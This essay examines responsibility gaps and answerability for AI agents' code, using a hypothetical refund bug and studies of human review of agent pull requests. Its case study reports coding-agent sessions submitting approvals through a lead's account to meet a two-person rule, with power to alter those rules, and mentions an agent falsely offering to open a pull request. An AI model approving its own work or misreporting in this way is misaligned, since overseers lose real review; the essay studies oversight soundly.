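Joan Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap is one of two older problems, depending on what we think an AI system is. In a 2024 summary of the paper, Llorca Albareda writes that if the system is a morally responsible agent, we should think of it as we think of companies and other groups that may be responsible as a whole, and that if it is not, we have the problem of many hands.

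That problem has two forms. In the form Bovens describes, outsiders cannot find out who did what. In the other, they can, but each person's part seems too small to blame them for. Both forms can occur without computers. Da Silva gives an example from Philip Pettit, in which a committee of three decides whether to cut pay at an employee-owned firm to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. Suppose each member says no to a different question and yes to the other two. Each question then passes two to one, so the cut goes ahead even though all three members would have opposed it. If an employee complains, each member can point to a question on which they voted no.

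The first form of the problem barely arises inside the retailer, because the platform records who set the task and who approved the draft. It is more serious at the provider, where many people may have shaped the model. Llorca Albareda grants that AI adds something new, since someone now has to answer for huge collections of training data and the criteria used in training.

The second form fits the retailer better. In an ordinary case of many hands, people's contributions add up to the whole outcome. The retailer's staff contributed a correct instruction, a quick approval and a rule requiring only one approval, which all seem small. Together they add up to a request, a permission and an approval, none of which is the choice of the order date. Llorca Albareda is right to direct attention to the organisation, but no person there made that choice.

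Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. In an epistemic gap, it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a control misalignment, the wrong people have control. The retailer's trouble looks more like a control misalignment, because the engineer could stop the draft but the product manager knew better what the refund rule was supposed to do.

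### Accountability sinks

An organisation can also arrange its work so that nobody can reach the people who ought to answer for it. The business writer Dan Davies, in a 2024 book on how large organisations make decisions, calls this an "accountability sink". It may be a rule book, a set of best practices or a computer system. Staff follow the procedure, so no one seems responsible for the result, and complaints don't reach anyone who could change it.

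The retailer could create one by accident. A customer phones about a refused refund and reaches a helpline worker who had no part in the decision and can only read the refusal aloud. The product manager asked for the right thing, the engineer gave the required approval, and everyone obeyed the rule set by the head of payments.

This differs from the gap Matthias describes, in which nobody had enough control over the harm. Somebody designed the refund procedure and could explain it, but the customer has no way to ask them. Vallor and Vierkant similarly argue that modern organisations rarely put the people who work on AI systems in general in a position where those harmed can call on them to answer. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) traces responsibility gaps to how organisations structure delegation, not to the complexity of the technology.

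If that is correct, organisations can fix much of the problem. The retailer could let the helpline worker pass a case to someone with the authority to question the engineer. It would still have to decide which of its people owes the customer an answer.

### Kiener's strict answerability

Kiener thinks that AI leaves us with too many answerable people, not too few. His test for answerability is whether someone caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. The careful lorry driver meets this test. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault.

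Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When a person fails to do something they had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, but didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had an obligation to protect pedestrians, and now that a pedestrian is dead, he has a reason to do the next best thing.

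Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer. Brushing them off would be disrespectful and so add a second harm to the first, whereas answering treats them as people who have a claim on him. In Kiener's view, the driver owes them this answer even if they already know every fact, including that he drove carefully, because they are still entitled to hear it from him.

Kiener's argument is weakest where he borrows from Gardner. Gardner writes about people who didn't do what they had reason to do, whereas the driver, by assumption, did everything his obligation required. Kiener therefore has to count a careful act with a terrible result as another way of falling short. A critic could say that the driver owes the parents only the decency that anyone at the scene would owe them. But most people would expect more from the driver than from his passenger, and Kiener's account explains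 why.

### Why answerability does not divide like a pie

Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each is fully responsible for the death, though not solely responsible, because a second wrongdoer does not excuse the first. Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the point that one person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved.

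Failures of AI systems are more often like a shooting in which both bullets were needed to kill the victim. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The car speeds up, the tyres slip and it crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

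Kiener holds that Carol and Dan each answer for the whole crash, because partly causing an outcome is different from causing part of it. If two assassins help to cause a death, each helps to cause all of it, since a death cannot be split between them. He also holds that a person either is answerable or is not. Someone who contributed only a little may have a weaker obligation to answer, and it may make sense to ask others first, but they still have to answer if asked.

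The test does exclude people whose actions made no difference. If a fault in a backup system would have crashed the car anyway, but Dan's settings crashed it first, the designer of the backup is not answerable for the crash. Likewise, an engineer at the retailer is not answerable for the draft her colleague approved, even if she would have approved it had the colleague been away.

### The five parties in the refund case

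Here is how Kiener's two conditions apply to each party.

| Party | Contribution to the wrong refusals | Obligation to guard against them |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Set the task and gave it to an agent | Yes, as the person changing the refund rule |
| Engineer | Approved the draft | Yes, as its reviewer |
| Head of payments | Let agents edit refund code with a single approval | Yes, as the person in charge of refund work |
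| Retailer | Used the code to turn down claims | Yes, directly to its customers |
| Provider | Built and sold the agent that wrote the line | Probably, but only a general one to supply an agent that writes sound code |

The engineer is the clearest case among the individuals. Whether the head of payments qualifies depends largely on how we describe the contribution. Setting a rule that one approval is enough is an act, but failing to ask for a second is an omission, and Kiener deliberately leaves aside how omissions fit his account. The product manager qualifies even though the instruction was correct, because the test does not depend on fault.

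The provider's answerability is the hardest to judge. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the risks that normally come with it. The provider's staff have probably never heard of the retailer. They had an obligation to guard against this harm if we describe it as a loss caused by faulty code, but perhaps not if we describe it as a wrongly refused refund. The number of answerable people therefore depends on how broadly we describe a type of harm, and Kiener gives no rule for deciding that.

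The conditions do rule out some contributors. Couriers who delivered late helped cause the refusals, but they were obliged to deliver on time, and nobody expected them to guard against errors in the retailer's refund code.

On Kiener's account, people can be answerable for the refusals because they contributed to them and should have been guarding against them, even though no person chose the order date. This is an important advantage over treating the case as one of many hands.

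### The trouble with abundance

According to Kiener, when so many people are answerable, nobody can hold all of them to account in practice. If each of the 4,000 customers demanded an answer from each of the five parties, the parties would owe 20,000 answers. But Kiener also thinks that picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust, because the others are answerable too. In law too, when several parties are liable for a harm caused by AI, some may escape liability altogether, according to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025).

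Asking the biggest contributor first would be less arbitrary, but Kiener's discussion shows that contributions are hard to measure. On one theory, causing something means transferring energy to it, so an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill contributed more than one whose bullet was fatal only in combination with another. On a second theory, causing something means making a difference to whether it happens. This reverses the ranking, because the death depends on each bullet only when both were necessary. Neither theory helps the retailer much, because nobody can measure the energy in an approval, and the second theory ranks the three employees equally if the task, the permission and the approval were all necessary.

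A ranking by role seems more promising. If the retailer announces in advance that the head of payments will answer to customers for refund errors, choosing that person on Monday is no longer arbitrary. The second half of Kiener's dilemma therefore seems less serious for an organisation that has planned for failure than for strangers in a road accident.

Having more people answerable does not guarantee a better answer, either. Like the lorry driver, all five parties might meet their obligation by truthfully saying that they did their best, and the customers might still not know why the code used the order date.

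Other critics deny that strict answerability is real moral responsibility, or say that it leaves a gap in blame. Kiener responds that a gap exists only where we feel a need for someone to be responsible. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, and we don't call that a gap. He suggests that a good system of answering would also remove the need for blame, except where an inquiry finds that someone was at fault.

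This is easier to accept for late refunds than for deaths. It also concerns only one part of accountability. Bovens's definition also requires that the forum be able to impose consequences, and most organisations punish people only when they are at fault. As a result, many people could owe an answer even if it would be unfair to punish any of them.

### Becoming answerable by saying so

In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps. He argues that a person can fill such a gap by communicating the intention to be answerable for harm the system causes, either in advance or after the harm has happened. He models this on consent, as when a patient changes what a surgeon may do simply by communicating the intention to allow an operation.

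Champagne and Tonkens propose that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. Volunteering for blame doesn't make it fitting for a commander who did nothing wrong, and it adds nothing if the commander did do something wrong, because blame was already fitting. Answerability avoids this problem because it does not depend on fault.

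In later work, Kiener replies to the objection that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. If many people are already strictly answerable, a person who steps forward gives others permission to single that person out, rather than creating new responsibility. This permission removes the injustice of choosing one person among many. Kiener's book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025) draws on the way states waive their immunity in international law. The comparison suits this version of the idea because a state that waives its immunity lets a foreign court hear an existing claim that the state could have blocked.

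If a declaration works because the speaker was already answerable, it cannot fill a real gap in responsibility. The reply therefore does not answer the original objection in cases where Matthias is right that nobody was responsible.

### Whether an approval can be such an act

By pressing the approve button, the engineer tells others that she accepts the draft, but this does not by itself tell them that she will answer to customers for the result. Conventions can give a simple act further meaning, as when raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid. If whoever approves a change must answer for it under the retailer's rules, and the engineer knows this, her approval could also communicate that she will answer for the result.

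She would also have to be free to refuse. Consent given under threat is not valid, and it is doubtful that an engineer who must approve 50 drafts a day to keep her job takes on any responsibility by approving the last one. Kiener objects that the commanders could accept or reject responsibility only once, when they took the job, without knowing what harm might follow. A reviewer is better placed because she decides about each draft separately and can look at it first.

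Constantinescu (2025) reaches a similar requirement in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, which discusses avatars that use generative AI to speak and act on behalf of a real person. People who use these avatars give up control over the process to get more control over the result. Constantinescu argues that we can still hold them responsible under four conditions, which concern their understanding, how well the model fits them, their right of veto and their control over the outcome. An engineer who can refuse a draft has the veto, but whether she has the understanding depends on how she reviewed it.

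Even a free and informed declaration could do harm. A firm may find it convenient to have its most junior reviewer make the declaration and then stop asking questions. This would push her towards what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. On Kiener's own account, the firm may not do this, because one person's answerability does not reduce anyone else's. The engineer's declaration makes it fair to ask her first, but the head of payments and the product manager owe as much of an answer as they did before.

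A person can also declare herself answerable for work she can't explain. If the engineer only skimmed the draft, she can sincerely accept that she must answer for the code's use of the order date and still be unable to tell a customer why the code used it.

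## What a reviewer needs in order to answer for an AI agent's draft

When the head of payments asks an engineer why she approved an AI agent's code, the engineer must be willing to answer, but she must also have understood what the code did and what it was for, had enough time to read it, and had the authority to refuse it. She also needs to have had a way to check the code without relying on the agent's own description, because otherwise she can only repeat what the agent wrote.

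When one of these conditions fails, the retailer can still call the engineer to account, but her honest answer will mostly be about someone else's decision. If she had 50 drafts to approve that day, she can explain why she skimmed this one, and the head of payments then has to explain why she had so many to approve.

### Understanding the draft

The engineer could have seen from the faulty line that the code counted 30 days from the order date. To see that this was wrong, she also had to know that the rule counted from the delivery date. If a colleague had written the draft, she could have asked what they had in mind.

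*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of how agents change code review. In these sources, programmers complain that they have to reconstruct the purpose of an agent's code, because no person ever formed one, and that clean, conventional-looking code lowers their guard. The theory is based on programmers' beliefs, and the researchers present it as something for others to test.

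Reviewers also seem to ask agents for reasons less often than they ask people. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Requests for clarification, such as why the author removed something, made up 31% of reviewers' first comments on human-written code but only 17% on agents' code. Suggestions with no question and no stated fault made up 11.7% on human-written code and 32.6% on agents' code. Asking less often may be sensible, given how unreliable models' explanations are, but a reviewer who doesn't ask must find the reason elsewhere or approve the draft without it.

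### Unowned judgment

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for an evaluation, claim or decision that AI has shaped and that nobody is in a position to answer for. Owning a judgement does not depend on who typed the words. A person who writes every sentence of a text may not own the judgement in it if the central angle came from an AI system. Someone who uses a criticism written by a model does own it if they have checked it independently, agree with it and can defend it.

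Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. For its 2026 meeting, the machine learning conference ICML banned language models on one reviewing track and, on another, let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers later used hidden prompts to find apparent violations of the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye objects that detecting that a model was involved does not show which parts of a review it produced, or whether the reviewer could defend them.

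The engineer approved the refund draft without considering which date was right, so the choice of the order date is an unowned judgement. Ye suggests that institutions identify in advance the judgements that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. At the retailer, the date that starts the 30 days would be an obvious one to include. Ye offers no evidence that such checkpoints work, but they require less of a reviewer than having to understand everything.

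A reviewer may not even know that an agent wrote the draft. Ye describes journalists in Chinese newsrooms who kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might think them lazy. Programmers have a similar incentive to keep quiet. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests that change server configuration files. Within the same project, the merge rate for pull requests that disclosed an agent's involvement was 10.4 percentage points lower than for people's, while the rate for agents' pull requests without disclosure was 4.0 points lower.

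### Time to read

Some invented figures illustrate what happens when reviewers run short of time. Suppose that agents submit 40 drafts a day, that each takes 15 minutes to read properly, that 5% are faulty, and that careful reading catches 70% of faults. Reading them all properly takes 10 hours. On an average day, 2 of the 40 drafts are faulty, and the reviewers catch 1.4 and miss 0.6.

With only 5 hours, the reviewers can read 20 drafts. On average, these include one faulty draft, which gets through 30% of the time. The other faulty draft is in the unread half and always gets through, so an average of 1.3 faulty drafts get through each day. The table also shows two other ways to use the 5 hours.

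| What the reviewers do | Hours | Faults that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 40 drafts carefully | 10 | 0.6 |
| Read 20 at random and approve the rest unread | 5 | 1.3 |
| Skim all 40, catching 40% of faults | 5 | 1.2 |
| Read the 20 riskiest, which contain 80% of faults | 5 | 0.9 |

Lack of time also changes the kind of answer that reviewers can give. Reviewers who read every draft can describe what they checked in any draft where a fault got through. When they read only half, most of the faults that get through are in drafts that nobody opened, so they have no checks to describe.

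In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience from 31 countries, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. They coin the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when a draft looks finished but lacks a clear purpose, adequate tests or someone to maintain it. One respondent objected to authors who save ten minutes of their own time but take up an hour of the reviewer's.

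### How people review agents' pull requests

Agarwal and colleagues also studied pull requests on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. They sampled 3,000 projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, and collected the full history of the 2,860 they could still find. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that these projects merged had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests.

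Among projects that merge some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. Agarwal and colleagues infer that teams skip review where they think the risk is low. Tests seem a poor place to skip it, because reviewers rely on them. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 66.5% of respondents chose passing automated checks as a condition for starting to review an AI-written pull request, more than chose any other condition.

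The next table gives Agarwal and colleagues' figures for who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged across projects over the whole period.

| Who reviewed the change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

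The meaning of the second row depends on whether an agent counts as an author or a tool. If it is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and agents' work gets more independent review than people's. If it is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and agents' work gets less independent review than people's. For answerability, it seems better to treat the agent as a tool, because someone who worded the task badly is likely to misread the result in the same way.

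*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents received no review. But within the same projects, 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's received no review. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in both groups. The comments people wrote were different, however. On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests.

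Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues' finding that reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code, but more rounds do not necessarily mean more scrutiny. A round is one comment in a conversation about particular lines, and the count includes the agent's replies. The average for human-written code was 1.76 comments, so the increase is about a fifth of a comment. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then replied that it could not, and the reviewer complained about the false offer.

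*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work, and the study had no measure of code quality that could rule this out.

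Yu and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' evidence that review is becoming more common. Both could be right if more drafts get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely. The trend also varies between groups. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. In that code, people who run fleets of agents received a formal review from someone else on fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024.

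These records don't show how carefully anyone read. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 merged pull requests from agents had no exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. Some of that code may have been good enough not to need feedback or changes.

### The authority to refuse

Reviewers often refuse agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that in five projects someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. The projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests in both groups. Without such an approval, they merged 12% of agents' pull requests but 61% of people's, mostly because people merged their own work. So in these projects, a refusal usually stopped an agent's draft.

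Rahman and colleagues asked people how likely they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, a code change that had passed its automated checks. For refactorings, 52.3% said they were likely or very likely to accept one from a person, but only 19.7% said the same for one from an AI. For low-risk tidying the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%, and for security-sensitive code they were 8.4% and 5.4%. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the researchers treat the gaps as upper limits. People may also act differently in real reviews than they say they would in a survey.

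The evidence on refusals comes from public projects, where code maintainers can usually reject a change without risking their jobs. The engineer at the retailer can also reject a change, but a product manager may have promised the new rule by the weekend. If refusing drafts damages her standing, her authority to refuse them is mainly formal.

### A check that does not depend on the agent

An agent can write tests along with the code. If it assumed that the 30 days start on the order date, its tests would probably contain the same assumption, and the faulty code would pass. A respondent to Rahman and colleagues' survey similarly complained that AI tools produce many tests that miss important cases while making the code look thoroughly tested.

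A second AI system may help, but many AI reviews are not independent. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent was the first to review an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. The engineer could have done a better check with very little effort by taking a real parcel that arrived three weeks late, asking the product manager whether the customer should get a refund, and running the new code on it.

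### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has the time, authority and means to check may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong.

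In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students performed a simulated flight task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of these occasions, and almost a quarter followed it on all six.

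These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still averaged more correct responses than the students without it, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. An aid can therefore improve the average result while making people worse at catching its mistakes, even when they know it is sometimes wrong. The engineer may have made an omission error of this kind if nothing in the agent's description drew her attention to the date.

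### Whether accountability makes people check

Holding reviewers accountable would partly solve the problem if people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a similar flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, lists this among the experiments in which accountability improved performance, but finds surprisingly little such research on people who work with machines.

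In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence that accountability works, because the researchers did not assign that feeling, and careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable.

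In their 1999 review of the wider research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock had already suggested why results differ. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and don't know what their audience thinks. People must also believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reached the decision and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

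*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested an explanation for this. People who know their audience's view can save effort by moving towards it. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Only people who have made no commitment and do not know the audience's view have to think through the objections someone might raise.

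The retailer's arrangements fit these conditions badly. The engineer knows on Friday that her colleagues want the change merged, so the easiest way to satisfy them is to approve it. By Monday she has committed herself, and the questions are more likely to make her defend the review than learn from it. The retailer would do better to tell reviewers in advance that someone outside the team will pick some approvals at random and ask how they checked them.

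Recent research on AI gives this only limited support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The result about effort matters for code review, where approving takes one click and refusing means writing an explanation and reading a second draft. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology.

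### Green's objection to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring a person to check an algorithm's decisions can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such checks. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, while others require a human to make the final decision or to review the decision meaningfully. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can carry out these checks, and Green finds that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably.

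The second part of the argument is that adding a human check lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm it could not defend using alone. The check does little to correct the algorithm, but it reassures the public and gives the agency and the vendor a junior employee to blame. The retailer's rule that one person must approve each draft could work the same way. It may have made the head of payments comfortable with letting agents edit refund code, even though nobody had measured how many errors reviewers catch.

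Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned human checks work, and the public should be able to review and approve that justification. The proposal does not call for removing people from decisions. For the retailer, the main question would become whether the head of payments had grounds to expect anyone in the engineer's position to catch such errors, rather than whether the engineer read carefully.

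### Making review work

Green's main examples are predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will offend again if a judge releases them. The judge cannot test such a prediction before deciding, but a reviewer can test code by running it on cases with known answers. The evidence that people supervise algorithms badly is therefore a weaker objection to code review, provided that reviewers test the code and do not just read it.

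Research on over-reliance on AI supports this approach. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises findings that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. The engineer could write down what should happen to a late parcel before she opens the draft, then check whether the code does that.

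Drafts can also arrive in a form that is easier to check. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted large changes split into stages, and they wanted evidence suited to the risk. For a database change, this might be a trial run and a plan for reversing the change. For the refund rule, it could be a list of last month's claims that the new code would decide differently. The engineer would then have seen thousands of new refusals before any customer received one.

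Sampling approved drafts can help estimate how many faulty ones get through. Suppose a second person spends an hour a day rereading 4 approved drafts. At the illustrative rate of 1.3 faults a day, the sample would include a faulty draft about once every eight working days. That is too slow to protect customers, but over several months it would give the head of payments a rough estimate. Slipping drafts with known faults into the queue would give an estimate sooner. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone has approved many drafts in a row.

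All of these measures take some of the reviewers' time. If they don't have enough, the retailer can limit the number of drafts. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted a cap on how many AI-written pull requests one contributor may have open at once. In the illustrative calculation, 5 hours is enough to read 20 drafts carefully. If the agents opened only 20, 0.3 faults a day would get through instead of 1.3, but the retailer would lose half of the agents' output.

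## What an approval record shows about who decided

Before the head of payments can ask anyone to justify the refund change, somebody has to find out who decided to accept it. People may not remember one approval among 50, and after a costly mistake they may not want to, so a forum usually starts with the records. The platform shows that the engineer's account approved the draft on Friday afternoon. She is the obvious person to question, but the record does not prove that she decided to accept the change.

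### What a platform stores

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a technical reference for programmers, lists what the platform records about each review, mainly the account that submitted it, the time, the exact version of the code, and a state such as "approved" or "changes requested". A reviewer who requests changes through this interface must also write a comment, but a reviewer who approves doesn't have to, so the record of an approval may not include a reason.

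The record identifies which version of the code the engineer approved. If someone had added the order date after her approval, the record would show that she had accepted earlier code without that line. But it doesn't show whether she opened the file, how long she spent on it, or whether she knew that the rule counted from delivery. She may not even have submitted the approval herself, because software with access to her account can do that too.

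GitHub also keeps an audit log of events across an organisation. Farrag and Saber found that the log's entry for a review does not record whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, and that GitHub keeps the entry for 180 days. They conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from these records who had endorsed the change. This seems too strong, because the review attached to the pull request does record whether the reviewer approved. But neither record shows what the approver assessed.

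### Seventy-one approvals at a fintech startup

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes what happened when agents used people's accounts at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which includes a check on how a firm controls changes to its software. The audit does not require a second reviewer, but the company chose to use second reviews as its evidence of that control. Its rule barred anyone from merging a change into the main code until an account other than the author's had approved it and an automated check had passed.

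Manji, the technical lead, ran many sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at the same time. Some wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' work and relayed approvals, and another handled merging. They all worked through his GitHub account. The company's two engineers also used agents, through their own accounts.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji found signs of an agent's involvement in 657 of them. In the first ten weeks, before the team enforced its rule, only 103 of 391 merges had both a valid approval and a passed check. These figures leave out routine updates by a bot. From 3 October the team enforced the rule without exceptions, and all 263 merges into the main code had an approval from a second account and a passed check, both for the exact version that went in.

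Manji then searched the saved transcripts of his agent sessions for commands that submitted approvals and matched each one to an approval on GitHub. He checked 15 matches by hand, and all were correct. Of the 263 merges, 192 had an approval from an engineer's account. The other 71, or 27%, had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also had a label showing that an engineer's agent had worked on it. GitHub recorded these as one colleague approving another's work, although one agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval.

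These figures do not show how many of the 71 changes went in without a human decision. Sometimes Manji had already decided, and a session passed on his approval. At other times he left the decision to a session he had told to look for faults. Both produced the same entry on GitHub, and he kept no record of which was which, so nobody can now establish who decided. The number of merges that no person judged could be small or close to 71.

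The records don't show whether Manji or an agent made a given decision, so a forum that wants to question him, such as an auditor, can't tell whether to ask what he checked or why he let the agent decide. He can answer for setting up the arrangement, but his account of any one approval would rest on memory. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Manji expects that an auditor would read the approvals of these changes as his own, and he plans to disclose that agents submitted them.

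Manji's account had permission to change the approval rules as well as approve changes, so agents that shared it could also alter the rules they worked under.

### What the engineers' approvals meant

The 192 merges with an engineer's approval may not have involved a person reading the code either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he sent each engineer five questions. One replied that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review that would appear under the engineer's name. The engineer then read the agents' findings and the draft, and decided whether to post it. When asked how far they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

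Manji concludes that the first engineer's approval means that a person has checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not that the person has read every line. A team could reasonably choose this meaning, although someone who checks only the agents' findings may miss whatever the agents missed. But an outsider who sees the approval on GitHub has no way of knowing that it means this.

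The same engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and the team merged the changes without the fix. Anyone who later checked the record to see who had accepted the faulty figure would have found the name of the one person who had objected to it.

The study is limited to one repository and three people, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to describe, and manages the two engineers whose answers he reports. He also used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. Client confidentiality prevents him from releasing the transcripts, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching, and no auditor has yet assessed the evidence. His main finding exposes a weakness in his own approvals, which makes it hard to dismiss as self-serving.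 The study shows that a team's records can fully comply with a two-person rule without the team knowing whether two people were involved, but it does not show how often this happens elsewhere.

### AI systems that may approve changes

At Bashi AI, agents approved changes through a person's account. Some companies now sell AI reviewers with a built-in ability to approve changes. GitHub's announcement *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) introduced an option for its AI reviewer to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or a single project and limit it to certain files. If someone changes the code afterwards, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

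A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's products can therefore both write a change and review it. But according to the documents that Farrag and Saber collected, the coding agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and an approval from the person who gave it the task does not count towards the required number of approvals.

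The coding tool Cursor had a similar feature before GitHub did. (Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the tool became Grok Build on 30 November, after SpaceX bought the company.) Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that rates the risk of each change and may approve it if the risk is below a limit the team sets. Teams can write policy files for particular parts of the code. The agent withholds approval if Cursor's other AI reviewers report a problem that needs a person's attention. Cursor warns that the feature does not replace a full code review.

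Smaller companies offer similar features. cubic's *Auto-approval* is off by default, and customers can test it before it submits real approvals. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* is still in beta, and the company recommends it only for low-risk changes.

*Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer* is a programmer's account of a trial at the software company Framer. Framer's chief technology officer agreed to accept the risk for a month while the team watched the results. In 30 days the system approved 155 pull requests in one repository, and the team saw none that a person would have firmly rejected. This is encouraging, but the system approved only changes it rated as low-risk, and the account's author had pushed for the trial.

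Framer also added a safeguard for changes where the agent cannot determine whether the new behaviour is intended. Someone other than the author must first agree to the general approach in the company's chat system. This might not have caught the refund error, because a colleague could have agreed to a 30-day limit without seeing which date the code used.

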